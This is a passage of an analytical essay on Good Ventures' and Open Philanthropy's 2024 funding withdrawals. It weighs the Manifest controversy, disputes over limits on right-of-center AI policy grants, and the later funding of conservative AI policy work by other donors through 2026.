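Manifest is a festival for people interested in forecasting and prediction markets, where traders bet on future events. The company Manifold held it at Lighthaven on June 7–9, 2024. A week later the *Guardian* published an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston. According to Quillette's *Enemies of Free Thought* (2024), the article alleged that FTX money had helped Lightcone buy Lighthaven and that conferences there had given a platform to racists and eugenicists. The Quillette piece called the report shabby and described an event of mathematics lectures and debates about AI.

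Some people who thought the article was flawed still agreed with its central complaint. In *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, an attendee saw no strong evidence that Lightcone's staff had done anything wrong but agreed that the event had hosted "a lot of problematic people". Critics objected in particular to speakers who promote "human biodiversity", a label for the claim that racial groups differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. They also singled out the writer Richard Hanania, who once wrote for white supremacist outlets and has since renounced that work.

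Lightcone rented out the venue but did not choose the guests. Austin Chen, one of the organizers, wrote in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024) that he had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests, and asked people to blame him rather than Lighthaven. He had looked for notable people attendees would enjoy hearing. He did not endorse all their views, and found some of Hanania's Twitter posts distasteful. Chen later said that Manifest had never received money from Open Philanthropy. Any connection to Moskovitz's money therefore ran through Lightcone.

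Good Ventures announced the exits two days before the *Guardian* article appeared, after telling the affected grantees, so the article can't have caused them. Manifest had ended only five days before the announcement. But people were arguing about its speakers while Moskovitz was explaining himself. When a reader told him it was unfair to blame rationalists for Hanania's presence at Manifest, he replied that rationalists were the ones who made room for such people, even in "guest" spaces.

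This exchange is the best evidence that Moskovitz objected to racist views rather than to conservatism. The disputed speakers stood out for their views on race or their past associations, not for supporting lower taxes or a Republican candidate. A commenter on the forum's post about the podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (2025), who admitted knowing little of the background, argued that Moskovitz had cut ties mainly because he thought racism was wrong and did not want to pay for it, and that Habryka had recast a moral disagreement as a worry about appearances. Moskovitz named neither racism nor conservatism in his remarks about platforms and fringe opinions, so this reading of his motives remains an inference, though a reasonable one.

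Chen gave a different explanation. After Tremlett (2024), in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, asked affected groups to share their experiences, Chen wrote, without giving a source, that he understood Moskovitz and his advisers to dislike the rationalist brand because it attracted "right-coded folks". The two explanations may describe many of the same people, because most American public figures who promote claims about race and intelligence are on the right. A funder who avoids those figures by excluding whole communities will probably also exclude some conservatives who reject their claims.

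But an objection to racism doesn't explain the other exits. It has no bearing on shrimp welfare or digital minds, and nothing in FAI's grant records suggests that Good Ventures objected to the think tank on those grounds. Of the reasons Moskovitz gave, his reluctance to answer for work he did not strongly believe in covers the most cases. That reluctance could extend to a conservative think tank without any ban on conservatives, especially if its other programs promoted policies he opposed.

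He distanced himself from the rationality community in 2024, but by 2026 he was again supporting groups close to it, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Habryka's Lightcone Commons.

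## Did the limits cover all right-of-center work and outreach to Republicans?

In autumn 2024, people around Open Philanthropy argued publicly over whether Good Ventures refused to fund any right-of-center policy work. An Open Philanthropy staff member eventually confirmed that Good Ventures had limits on right-of-center AI advocacy, but said they were much narrower than critics believed.

### How the dispute unfolded

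Habryka raised the issue in a forum comment before the November election, warning at the start that he was speculating. He was confident of the broad trends but thought he was more likely than usual to have things wrong. As far as he could piece together from what he had heard, he wrote, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund any policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He blamed Moskovitz, who was very active in the Democratic Party and, in Habryka's view, did not want to be associated with anything that looked right-wing.

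When readers asked for examples, Habryka replied that he knew of no public ones and felt uneasy about disclosing what he had heard privately. One reader raised the Horizon Fellowship, which is nonpartisan and places fellows in both Democratic and Republican congressional offices. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy supported explicitly bipartisan work and was not selecting for ties to the left. He also thought many of its staff would love to support more organizations on the right, but that Moskovitz's constraints prevented them. So his position was already narrower than his most quoted sentence. He was describing a barrier for right-leaning organizations and a risk for neutral ones that came to look right-leaning.

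Austin Chen copied the quoted sentence, without its qualifications, into Tremlett's thread about lost funding, where someone replied, "This is false." The notes to the podcast with Habryka attribute the reply to "Zach", and the same words appear among the forum comments of Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and the forum. He took that job in February 2024 after serving as Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, according to the Centre's staff profile, *Zachary Robinson*. He was therefore well informed about Open Philanthropy but did not speak for it. He had also briefly managed its criminal justice reform program, which had supported a prominent conservative organization.

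Habryka objected to Robinson's bare denial. He said he had talked to several people at or close to Open Philanthropy who seemed to agree that it was very hesitant to fund anything "right-coded", or associated with the right. He then drafted the answer he thought Robinson should have given, which was that Open Philanthropy had become much more hesitant about right-leaning political organizations, but that it was too strong to say it would fund nobody near the right, since a good enough project could often overcome the bias. Habryka was sure that Robinson believed something like this. If so, they disagreed mainly about how firm the hesitation was.

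In clarifications after the election, Muehlhauser wrote that reducing catastrophic AI risk through public policy was neither a liberal nor a conservative goal, and that almost all the American work his team supported was nonpartisan or bipartisan. He considered work aimed at conservative audiences especially urgent and neglected, and said his team regularly recommended right-of-center opportunities "to several funders". A reader named Jason noticed that Muehlhauser had not mentioned Good Ventures in that statement, and asked whether to infer anything from the omission.

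Muehlhauser answered that Good Ventures had indicated some time earlier it didn't think it was the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He said the boundaries were somewhat fuzzy, very different from what Habryka had described, and might change. Another reader asked which kinds of advocacy he meant and got no reply.

Muehlhauser's answer is the best evidence about the limit, because his team had to know which recommendations Good Ventures would turn down. He had reason to play down a restriction set by his organization's largest donor, and he mentioned it only when a reader pressed him, so his confirmation that a limit existed is more reliable than his estimate of how much it covered. Habryka thought most readers of the original post would have concluded that Good Ventures had no particular reluctance about the political right.

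### What the rule could have been

The participants were arguing about at least three different possibilities:

- Good Ventures would not fund right-of-center policy work on any subject.
- It would not fund certain kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy.
- It had no formal rule, and staff were guessing from its general preferences what it would accept.

Each possibility would have affected different organizations. Under a ban on all right-of-center policy work, a conservative think tank could not have received money even for work on housing or foreign aid. Under a limit on certain AI advocacy, it could still have applied for funding for other projects, and perhaps for AI research that involved no lobbying. If there was no rule, the outcome would have depended on how willing a particular staff member was to risk annoying the donor.

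### The counterexamples

Robinson's defenders tried to disprove the broadest version with grants to three organizations.

| Organization | Country | Subject | Years of awards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niskanen Center | United States | Immigration | 2015–2020 | $960,000 |
| American Conservative Union | United States | Criminal justice | 2016–2021 | $612,000 |
| Civita | Norway | Foreign aid | 2023–2025 | about $395,000 |

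The Niskanen Center is a think tank that grew out of the American libertarian movement. Open Philanthropy's *Niskanen Center* lists three grants to the center, all for immigration policy. The second, from January 2018, provided $400,000 over two years. By then the center was spending about $1 million a year on immigration, according to Good Ventures' *Niskanen Center*, so the grant covered roughly a fifth of that spending.

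These grants are weak evidence about AI policy funding after 2024, because the last one dates from January 2020, more than four years before the Good Ventures announcement. The work was also easy for a Democratic donor to support, because the center wanted to lower barriers to immigration, a goal that many people on the left share. Even the commenter who raised the example described the center as centrist with a libertarian bent, not definitively right-leaning.

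Good Ventures labeled the 2020 award an exit grant, meant to give the center's immigration team one more year of support, so the term was in use long before the 2024 withdrawals. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with no conservative affiliation that does research and advocacy on extreme AI risks, also received an exit grant in October 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety* lists that grant as about $1.87 million, meant to last about a year. The label on the final payment to FAI is therefore not enough to show a political motive.

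The American Conservative Union is a stronger counterexample because it is clearly not centrist: it hosts CPAC, the best-known annual gathering of American conservatives. The support began with $200,000 in May 2016 for the work of Pat Nolan, who led the group's criminal justice efforts, according to Open Philanthropy's *American Conservative Union Foundation*. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to build new constituencies for reform and hoped Nolan could coordinate conservative voices and increase Republican support. The $150,000 grant in 2021 had the same purpose and went to the group's Nolan Center for Justice, which Good Ventures described as trying to win over the conservative base and conservative policymakers in Congress and the states.

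This was conservative-facing work by a conservative organization, but it was about prisons, not AI. It shows that Moskovitz and Tuna had once been willing to pay conservatives to persuade other conservatives. But the arrangement ended well before the dispute. Fox News' *Former progressive makes STUNNING admission on BLM* reports that Open Philanthropy spun off its criminal justice program in 2021 as Just Impact, with $50 million in seed funding. A Coefficient Giving spokesperson told the outlet that Open Philanthropy had supported such projects until late 2021. Moskovitz had since become less willing to answer for what his grantees did, so a grant from before that change is poor evidence of what he would accept afterward.

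Only Civita has a grant recent enough to help answer this question. Open Philanthropy's *Civita Aid Policy Program* describes Civita as a right-of-center Norwegian think tank and puts its first award, made in September 2023, at about $155,000. *Civita Aid Policy Program 2025* reports a renewal of about $240,000 in 2025. In Norwegian kroner, the renewal was 50% larger than the first award. Open Philanthropy had publicly cited Civita's work with conservative lawmakers as an example of building right-of-center support for aid.

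Open Philanthropy therefore recommended money for a right-of-center organization after June 2024, so there was no ban covering right-of-center groups in every country and on every subject. Habryka replied that he had obviously meant American politics, that "right of center" means something quite different in Norway, and that polarization in the United States caused the problem. His reply is fair, because a grant for discussions of Norwegian aid policy would be unlikely to embarrass an American donor among Democrats, and it doesn't show whether that donor would pay a Republican-aligned group to lobby Congress about AI.

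### Grants after the announcement

Habryka tried to find a better test by giving OpenAI's o1-preview a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's grants since January 2024 and asking whether any went to a right-of-center political organization in the United States. The model found none. Another participant suggested asking the same question about the left, and the model identified 11 of the 151 grants, totaling about $6.4 million, or roughly 4% of the money.

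None of the 11 grants concerned AI. They funded, among other things, two groups campaigning for more housing construction, a study tour about health aid in Ghana, advocacy for Korean foreign aid, and the Plant Based Foods Association, which received $2.5 million. The participant who had suggested the second question doubted that the housing groups were on the left, and thought the model had classed animal welfare and global health as left-wing partly because the people who work on them tend to be. Habryka agreed that the model's answer wasn't great. The contrast between 11 grants and none is therefore not evidence that Open Philanthropy treated left-leaning AI policy groups better than right-leaning ones.

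The scan also missed FAI's exit grant. Good Ventures dates that grant to July 2024, and the latest grants the model listed were from June, so the spreadsheet may have ended too early. If it didn't, the model failed to recognize FAI as a conservative think tank. Habryka himself pointed out that Good Ventures had changed course less than a year before. It had made so few grants since then that a lack of right-of-center ones would have been weak evidence for his claim.

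The grants themselves don't settle the question either. The FAI award was a farewell payment, which either a broad ban or a narrow limit would have produced. In 2025, the AI policy organizations that received more than $1 million each through Open Philanthropy included the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, the research group GovAI, Global Shield, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. None of these is a conservative organization. But both of Good Ventures' grants to FAI were well under $1 million, so a list of the largest awards could easily omit a similar one. Grants made after October 2025 aren't evidence of the earlier rule, because Good Ventures had loosened it by then.

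On this evidence, a limit on certain kinds of AI advocacy is the most likely of the three possibilities. Muehlhauser described such a limit, and it fits the FAI case, since Good Ventures had paid FAI for "policy research and advocacy". It also fits the October 2025 promise to consider a *wider* range of right-of-center AI grants, which implies that the range had been narrower but not empty. A complete ban would be hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's account unless he was badly misinformed or misleading people. Staff guesswork can't be the full explanation, because he said Good Ventures had told his team about its reluctance.

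But the limit may have been only a preference that Good Ventures expressed in conversation. Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures "did indicate" its view, and fuzzy boundaries leave a lot of room for guessing. For an applicant near the edge, the difference between a loose rule and no rule would have mattered little in practice.

How broadly the limit applied would also depend on the motive behind it. One commenter in Tremlett's thread had no objection if Good Ventures was declining to pay for right-wing ideas it thought were bad, but considered it "a lot dodgier" if Moskovitz was avoiding anything that might reduce his influence with Democrats. A donor who dislikes particular ideas can still support a conservative group that doesn't promote them, while one worried about his standing in a party has reason to avoid the group altogether, or at least its most visible work. Muehlhauser's phrase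 fits either motive, because a think tank's ideas and party ties are both easiest to see in its advocacy.

### Paying other groups to talk to Republicans

Funding a conservative organization is different from funding a nonpartisan one that meets with Republicans, but the participants sometimes conflated the two. Habryka had written that any Open Philanthropy grantee that wanted to engage with people on the right "might just lose all of their funding". Muehlhauser disagreed, writing that Good Ventures "can and does directly fund lots of work" of that kind. He gave the Horizon fellows as an example and said many other grantees regularly dealt with Republicans. He expected them to do so more often now that Republicans were about to control the White House and both houses of Congress.

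Horizon is strong evidence that the limits did not cover all outreach to Republicans. The program deliberately places people in Republican offices, so Good Ventures would have known about its contact with Republicans, and it was still supporting Horizon months after the exits. Habryka accepted the example but thought Horizon's position was fragile. He saw a decent chance that its funding would be in danger if a former fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly credited the program, or if a scandal involved a fellow on the right. He did not think the same was true on the left. These were predictions, and he did not cite a case in which Good Ventures had punished a nonpartisan group for such an association with the right. He also attributed Horizon's good standing partly to its professional appearance, its avoidance of public statements and its probable willingness to accommodate almost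 any request from Open Philanthropy about messaging.

One commenter, who said he was more comfortable than Habryka with playing politics, doubted that such outreach was worth much. He argued that many of the "bipartisan" projects Open Philanthropy supported were quite left-leaning, and suggested asking what percentage of a group's staff were Republicans. He wrote that an organization whose staff is 90% Democratic can sometimes do real bipartisan work, but that it may also have few Republican contacts and only a cursory understanding of what Republicans think.

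Muehlhauser's description of the field supports part of this criticism. He wrote that most people in AI governance, whether or not his organization supported them, were personally left-of-center and had more contacts on that side. Unlike Habryka, who drew the opposite conclusion, he saw this as a reason to look for conservative projects. But the imbalance also means that the groups that kept their Good Ventures funding were, on average, less well placed to reach Republicans than the kind of group that lost it. Republican staff already regard people at a conservative think tank as their own, while a nonpartisan fellowship can put a knowledgeable person in their office but needs time to earn that kind of trust.

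An AI safety advocate who talked with Republican staffers in 2025 found that they weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. They were waiting to learn the Trump administration's official position, which the advocate expected to become clearer with its AI Action Plan that July. This is one person's experience, and advocates have some incentive to report that staffers are receptive. If Habryka was right about Horizon's habits, it is unlikely to provide a public account to compare with this one. Still, a trusted conservative group might have influenced staffers who were waiting for their party's position, and the months before the plan would have been a good time to try.

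### The incentive argument

Habryka's larger worry was about organizations that never asked for money. He argued that Good Ventures was encouraging the polarization of AI policy "with billions of dollars", because its grantees would stay away from the right to protect their funding. The argument needs four premises:

1. AI policy groups depend heavily on Good Ventures.
2. They can't see exactly where its limits are.
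3. Crossing a limit can cost a group all its Good Ventures money, and not just the money for the project in question.
4. Association with the right is more dangerous than association with the left.

If all four hold, a cautious manager will keep further from conservatives than the limit requires.

A group's financial risk from working with Republicans depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a group gets $1.6 million of its $2 million budget from Good Ventures, the 80% share that Todd thought was common, and is considering a $200,000 program for Republican offices. If the program carries a one-in-eight chance of losing all that support, the expected loss is $200,000, as much as the program costs. If Good Ventures would simply not fund the program, the group could look for another donor without risking the $1.6 million.

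Most participants accepted that the field depended too much on Good Ventures, and Berger had acknowledged this in his message accompanying Good Ventures' announcement. But AI policy was probably less dependent than other areas. Habryka conceded that his 95% estimate of Good Ventures' share could be substantially too high for Muehlhauser's AI governance and policy team, which would have handled conservative proposals.

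There is also good evidence that grantees couldn't see the limits. Good Ventures published no list, and Muehlhauser, who knew more than any applicant, called the boundaries fuzzy. Jason, the reader whose question had prompted that disclosure, argued that a funder so important to a field should be fairly open about what it won't support, so that others can adjust. He did not criticize Good Ventures for declining work that conflicted with its values. For example, someone who cares about a neglected area might decide to earn money and donate to it instead of working in it, but only if they know that the main funder has ruled it out.

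People had noticed before 2024 that reliance on one funder makes grantees cautious. *EA Funds organisational update* describes changes meant to make EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, clearly independent of Open Philanthropy. The hoped-for benefits included less reliance on a single funder and a greater willingness to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's own staff had proposed steps toward this separation, which suggests they took the problem seriously.

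*Ozzie Gooen's Shortform* described how such caution can arise without any threat. In Gooen's example, someone writes a post that upsets a person at Open Philanthropy, who silently holds a grudge and later doesn't fund the writer. The writer would never find out, so it makes sense for everyone in that position to be extra careful. The example is about personal criticism rather than party politics, but the same reasoning applies to any preference a funder keeps private.

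The evidence for a total loss of funding is mixed. Habryka's unnamed sources at Open Philanthropy had confirmed it for the excluded areas in general, and Lightcone had experienced it. But Muehlhauser's account suggests that a nonpartisan group would not lose its funding for meeting with Republicans. A group that started publishing conservative arguments under its own name might have been more likely to lose funding, but no one in the discussion described such a case.

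Habryka's claim that the danger was greater on the right rests mostly on his prediction about Horizon. Moskovitz also complained about being blamed for Chesa Boudin, so associations on the left could trouble him too. Habryka's claim is still plausible without a documented case, because a donor active in Democratic politics probably has more to lose among his allies from a link to a Republican cause than to a progressive one.

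### Replies to the argument

Muehlhauser answered that Good Ventures' limits shouldn't change what people did, because other donors had money for right-of-center AI policy work and good proposals were scarcer than funding. He also counted it in a proposal's favor if it was right-of-center. But the incentive argument predicts a shortage of proposals too, since founders who expect rejection don't apply. The timing supports Muehlhauser's answer better than the shortage does. His team had been looking for such projects for years, and if it found few before Good Ventures expressed its reluctance, that reluctance can't have caused the original shortage, though it could have prolonged it.

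He also had a simpler explanation for the field's distance from conservatives. If most people who work on AI governance are left-of-center and know other people on the left, they will tend to found and staff left-of-center organizations, whatever their donors prefer. This probably accounts for much of the imbalance. A funder's reluctance would then make an existing problem worse. That claim is more modest than Habryka's but easier to defend.

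Some people thought it had been right to focus on Democrats. Before the election, *The case for contributing to the 2024 US election* argued that the next president had a good chance of governing during a decisive period for AI risk. It predicted that Trump would have an outsized negative effect on AI policy because of incompetence, opponents of regulation in his camp, past corruption and anti-democratic leanings. After the election, a LessWrong commenter defended the focus on Democrats as a bet on the only outcome in which AI safety advocates could have had influence. The commenter thought Trump would do whatever people paid him to do, and that those who wanted faster AI development had more money.

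A safety researcher who replied to Habryka's original comment thought it could be reasonable, depending on the numbers, to give up a good deal of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding in exchange for more political influence. As an extreme example, he would have given up all of it if Open Philanthropy could choose the winning party in every presidential election until AI transformed the world. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy would have extremely little influence over who won, and that the effects of policy work depended on much finer details than which party held power. He also thought that quietly avoiding one of the two major parties was separately harmful because it misled everyone else about what was happening.

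The election argument is a reasonable defense of supporting Democratic candidates but a much weaker defense of neglecting Republican offices. Republicans would hold many seats in Congress whoever won the presidency, and contact with their staff would have been an easy way to hedge against a Democratic loss. The advocate who found Republican staffers undecided in 2025 had earlier urged the field to endorse only bills with co-sponsors from both parties. He thought it was careless to have pushed for President Biden's executive order on AI, which only one party supported. His conversations are also evidence against the view that nobody could reach Republicans under Trump, although finding open-minded staffers achieves much less than changing White House policy.

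### Whether groups actually avoided the right

There is much less direct evidence that groups changed their behavior. Habryka did not say that any of the organizations he had heard from were considering conservative policy work, and Moskovitz did not mention Republicans when he conceded a chilling effect. In the public debate, no AI policy group said it had dropped a program for Republican offices, turned down a conservative partner, or softened a report to keep Good Ventures' money.

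The replies to Tremlett allow a rough comparison, because that thread invited any organization affected by the funding shift to come forward. Rethink Priorities, a research group, described losses in its work on invertebrates, wild animals and, probably, digital minds. The head of Leaf, which runs programs for teenagers, wrote that it was short of money partly because Open Philanthropy had stopped supporting outreach to high school students. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which had received 80–90% of its funding through Open Philanthropy, said another foundation would cover the gap through 2026. No conservative AI policy group reported similar problems in the thread, not even FAI, which had received its exit grant only months earlier.

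FAI was silent too, so little can be inferred from the others' silence. A conservative organization had little to gain from telling an effective altruist forum that it had relied on one of the Democratic Party's biggest donors. A nonpartisan group that had quietly dropped a plan to work with Republicans had even less reason to speak up, since that meant admitting it in front of the funder it was trying not to offend.

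## Whether other donors filled the gap

Conservative groups that Good Ventures would not support could still ask other donors for money, as FAI did. Their success depended on how much those donors had to give and how many conservative groups had projects worth funding. People close to the grantmaking disagreed about both.

### What excluded groups could still reach

In December 2024 Todd guessed that many of the groups Good Ventures was not funding had recently had access to only about 25% of philanthropic capital for AI safety. He had just helped judge an SFF round and estimated that these groups faced a funding bar in it 1.5 to 3 times higher, presumably compared with groups Good Ventures would still support.

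These are one evaluator's estimates, and they cover far more than conservative groups. Todd was counting the rationality community and the other categories Good Ventures had dropped, as well as nuclear security work, foreign think tanks that did not want to look American-funded, and organizations that Open Philanthropy had judged too weak. The figures for conservative think tanks alone could be better or worse. Such groups can approach conservative foundations that would have no interest in LessWrong, and whose money he probably didn't count as AI safety capital. But some of the remaining AI safety donors may have been as wary of the political right as Moskovitz was.

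The 25% is also lower than his other figures would suggest. If Good Ventures supplied just over half of the field's philanthropic money, a group that lost access to it could still have approached the donors who supplied nearly half. Either Good Ventures' share was closer to three-quarters, or other donors also wouldn't fund many of these groups.

A higher bar hurts some projects much more than others. Suppose Good Ventures funds anything that does at least 10 units of good per $1,000, and a conservative think tank proposes a $300,000 project that would do 20. If the think tank has to turn to other donors, it can still get funding if their bar is 1.5 times as high (15 units per $1,000), but not if it is three times as high (30 units). Without funding, the project's 6,000 units of good are lost. Good Ventures can spend the same $300,000 on other projects at its own bar, which would produce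 3,000 units, so the net loss is 3,000 units. A project that would do 40 units per $1,000 gets funding in either case.

SFF gave more than $19 million in the 2024 round, against a target of $5–15 million, which suggests that its evaluators saw many good applications. Todd wrote that this still left gaps. SFF published a list of groups that would have received more if it had distributed another $5 million or $10 million, though Todd warned that evaluators had put less thought into those extra amounts.

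Todd suggested FAI to donors, among other groups. He thought Hammond's project there could use more money to host fellows, even after its award from SFF, but noted that the fellowship was new and that each additional fellow would probably add less than the last. So the one conservative group he named needed money to grow, a milder problem than Lightcone's shortfall at the time. Todd expected new donors, such as Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund, to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years.

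### Too little money or too few projects

Muehlhauser thought right-of-center AI policy had a greater shortage of good projects than of money. He estimated that "millions (maybe tens of millions)" of dollars were available. He wrote that his team had consistently helped such work find funders, but had found only a few projects it considered good enough after years of searching. Even a few million dollars would have paid for several grants the size of FAI's, and tens of millions would have exceeded the total SFF distributed in 2024.

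If he was right, conservative groups lost little when Good Ventures left, because other donors had more money than good projects to fund. But his claim depends on where his team set its bar. He would count a proposal that fell just short of it as evidence of too few good projects, even if a donor with a lower bar would think the proposal deserved funding.

Habryka doubted that outside donors could adequately replace Good Ventures. He understood Muehlhauser to have said that these donors turned down most of the grants Open Philanthropy referred to them, whereas Good Ventures had almost never done so in the past. He was unsure of the rate and allowed that they might fund as many as 60% of the referred grants. Even that would be a large change for a founder. If Open Philanthropy's staff like half of the proposals from a certain kind of founder, such a founder has about a 50% chance of being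 funded by a donor who accepts nearly every recommendation. If outside donors accept 40–60% of referrals, the chance falls to 20–30%, and someone deciding whether to leave a job might reasonably stay.

Habryka also thought Muehlhauser's search had missed people. He believed the team had little contact with most of those who could do good right-of-center work, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. He knew of one or two such projects that eventually got funding with some involvement from Open Philanthropy, and he had the impression that the involvement had slightly hurt. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had considered those projects weak, and he asked Habryka to send promising people to its open call for proposals.

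Application records could settle much of this. If money was scarce, Open Philanthropy's files from 2024 and 2025 would contain conservative proposals that staff rated above the bar for funding but no donor paid for. If projects were scarce, the files would contain few such proposals, and donors who had set aside money for right-of-center work would still have had it at the end of the year. The files would also contain few such proposals if founders stayed away, as Habryka theorizes, so testing his theory would require looking at changes over time. If he is right, applications from conservative groups should have fallen after Good Ventures made its reluctance known, and they should rise if founders come to believe it has become more open to them.

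A rise in conservative applications alone would prove little, since conservatives were becoming more interested in AI anyway. A better test would compare conservative applications to Open Philanthropy with those to SFF, whose attitude toward conservative groups had not obviously changed. If they rose at both, growing interest would be the likelier cause. Neither Muehlhauser nor Habryka gave such counts.

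The best account of how many people were available is in *Fighting for a Better Future*, written in spring 2026 by Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank. He called conservative AI policy "a virtually non-existent domain until quite recently" and estimated that it now had room for at least a couple dozen people. Many of them had met in a group chat in mid-2025, when they organized against a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the proposal from a larger bill. The group kept talking over the summer, met in September to plan for the next attempt to pass it, and then decided it needed a proper organization.

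This supports Muehlhauser's view that conservative projects were scarce in 2024. It is also some evidence against Habryka's explanation for the shortage, because Littlejohn's allies were responding to a bill they considered outrageous, and he does not mention any funder's attitude as a reason for their earlier absence. But those allies were mostly social conservatives concerned with children, families and workers. Habryka had in mind founders who already followed AI safety philanthropy and knew what its largest donor disliked, and Littlejohn's account would not show their absence.

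An advocacy group could also struggle to raise money for reasons other than conservative politics. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws, had no conservative affiliation. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that traditional donors would not keep it going and that it would have to close within 30 days unless it found more money, and it did close. A later forum post, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, blamed both hiring mistakes and donors who preferred research and set an unreasonably high bar for advocacy. SFF had given the center $288,000 in 2024, a little over half of what it gave FAI in the same round. A conservative group that lobbied would have faced the same preference for research, so its politics would not fully explain its difficulties.

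### The appeal to other donors

By October 2025 Open Philanthropy, about to become Coefficient Giving, was telling prospective donors that it could typically recommend grants it believed were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants that Good Ventures, its main funder, was still willing to make. It addressed this appeal to people who could give at least $250,000 a year, and it was already advising more than 20 individual donors with large commitments in the area.

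If other donors had filled the gaps that Good Ventures left, this ratio should have been close to 1. Donors would have funded the best neglected projects first and continued until the remaining ones were no better than Good Ventures' own marginal grants. A ratio between 2 and 5 more than a year after the exits implies that much valuable work was still short of money.

But Good Ventures' refusals were only one of four reasons Coefficient Giving gave for the advantage. It also thought that other donors could correct its blind spots and that the whole field was underfunded. Finally, it said that many policy groups need a mix of donors. Several of its leading grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so each dollar from another donor could allow them to accept about one more from Good Ventures.

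That arrangement can double the apparent value of a donation even if no project is twice as good. If a group's work does 1.5 times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grants, and each outside dollar brings in one from Good Ventures, the two dollars together do 3 units of good. Good Ventures' dollar would have done 1 unit elsewhere, so the outside donor is responsible for the other 2. If the group's work does three times as much good, the same calculation gives 5. Open Philanthropy did not show how it calculated its range, so some of the advantage may come from such matching.

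A donation to a conservative group that Good Ventures wouldn't support at all can't bring in additional money from Good Ventures, so any advantage has to come from the neglect of the group's work or from the new donor's identity. Coefficient Giving wrote that right-of-center groups benefit from "identifiably right-of-center funders" because a policy group's donors affect its influence. On that view, $500,000 from a conservative foundation would be worth more to a conservative think tank than the same sum from Moskovitz, even if he were happy to give it.

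The appeal is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's earlier account. If millions of dollars had been waiting for a handful of conservative projects, donors had little reason to look there for neglected opportunities, yet Open Philanthropy used some conservative groups as its example of work outside Good Ventures' scope. Promising groups may have appeared during 2025, which fits Littlejohn's account. Or Open Philanthropy, which was raising funds, may have chosen an example likely to interest conservative donors. The appeal did not include a separate ratio for conservative groups.

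### Who paid for conservative-facing work in 2025 and 2026

One AI safety funder other than SFF clearly gave money to a conservative organization. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, recommended $550,000 for the Institute for Family Studies, almost exactly what Good Ventures had first given FAI. The money supports a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", according to FLI's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026), and FLI's *2025 Grants* lists the grant among that year's awards. With Tallinn's 2026 award through SFF, the family institute's known support from AI safety donors totals $845,000.

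FLI's 2025 awards also include Organized Intelligence, a Utah initiative that brings religious perspectives to AI. Religious audiences in Utah overlap heavily with conservative ones, but the project is not a Republican policy group. FLI's money does not depend on Moskovitz. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes more than 1,500 donations since its founding in 2014, including a large unconditional gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021. Buterin isn't a conservative donor either, so FLI's grant broadened the family institute's support without giving it the kind of funder Open Philanthropy thought right-of-center groups most needed.

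Conservative organizations announced much larger sums. In November 2025 the America First Policy Institute (2025), a think tank close to the Trump administration, began a three-year, $10 million initiative called "Winning the AI Race". The institute called it the conservative movement's most significant investment in AI policy, workforce development and technology leadership. The agenda centers on American workers and leadership and is aligned with the administration's existing efforts. Some of the work may reduce severe risks from AI, but an initiative with these aims is a poor replacement for a grant to study those risks.

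The coalition that grew out of Littlejohn's group chat is closer to AI safety. It launched in March 2026 as the Alliance for a Better Future and planned to spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying and advertising, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Its members include the Heritage Foundation, the American Principles Project and the Institute for Family Studies. The alliance wants limits on AI products that harm children and protections for workers, but Littlejohn says it also aims to keep AI under democratic control, and its launch video raises the question of whether people will control AI or AI will control people. The coalition did not name its donors at its launch. Existing budgets covered some of the early work, since American Compass let Littlejohn work on the project for months.

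The largest sum went to elections. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group, a bipartisan nonprofit that supports stronger AI oversight, had raised that amount by the end of June 2026. It works with three political action committees, including Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republican candidates, beginning with more than $7 million in advertising for lawmakers such as Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Some of the money was for polling conservatives about AI.

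Before that project, the balance between the parties had varied. An early count by Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by technology companies, showed that Defending Our Values had raised $5.1 million and its Democratic counterpart $2.9 million. But in the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave the Democratic committee nearly $10 million, and Defending Our Values finished the quarter with less than $315,000.

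Most of these donors are anonymous. Public First Action does not have to name them, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes it for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs in a way that hides the original source. A news article posted by Rep. Lieu's office reports that the AI company Anthropic disclosed a $20 million contribution, which it restricted to public education about AI policy, and that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies had also given.

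Some newer donors have given directly to candidates. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) puts election spending by AI safety groups and individuals at $48 million for the 2026 cycle, across both parties. One donor, Jacob Eliosoff, runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community. He has supported Democrats and Republicans who seem open to taking AI risk seriously, and said he started giving because he feared the AI industry's money would scare politicians into silence.

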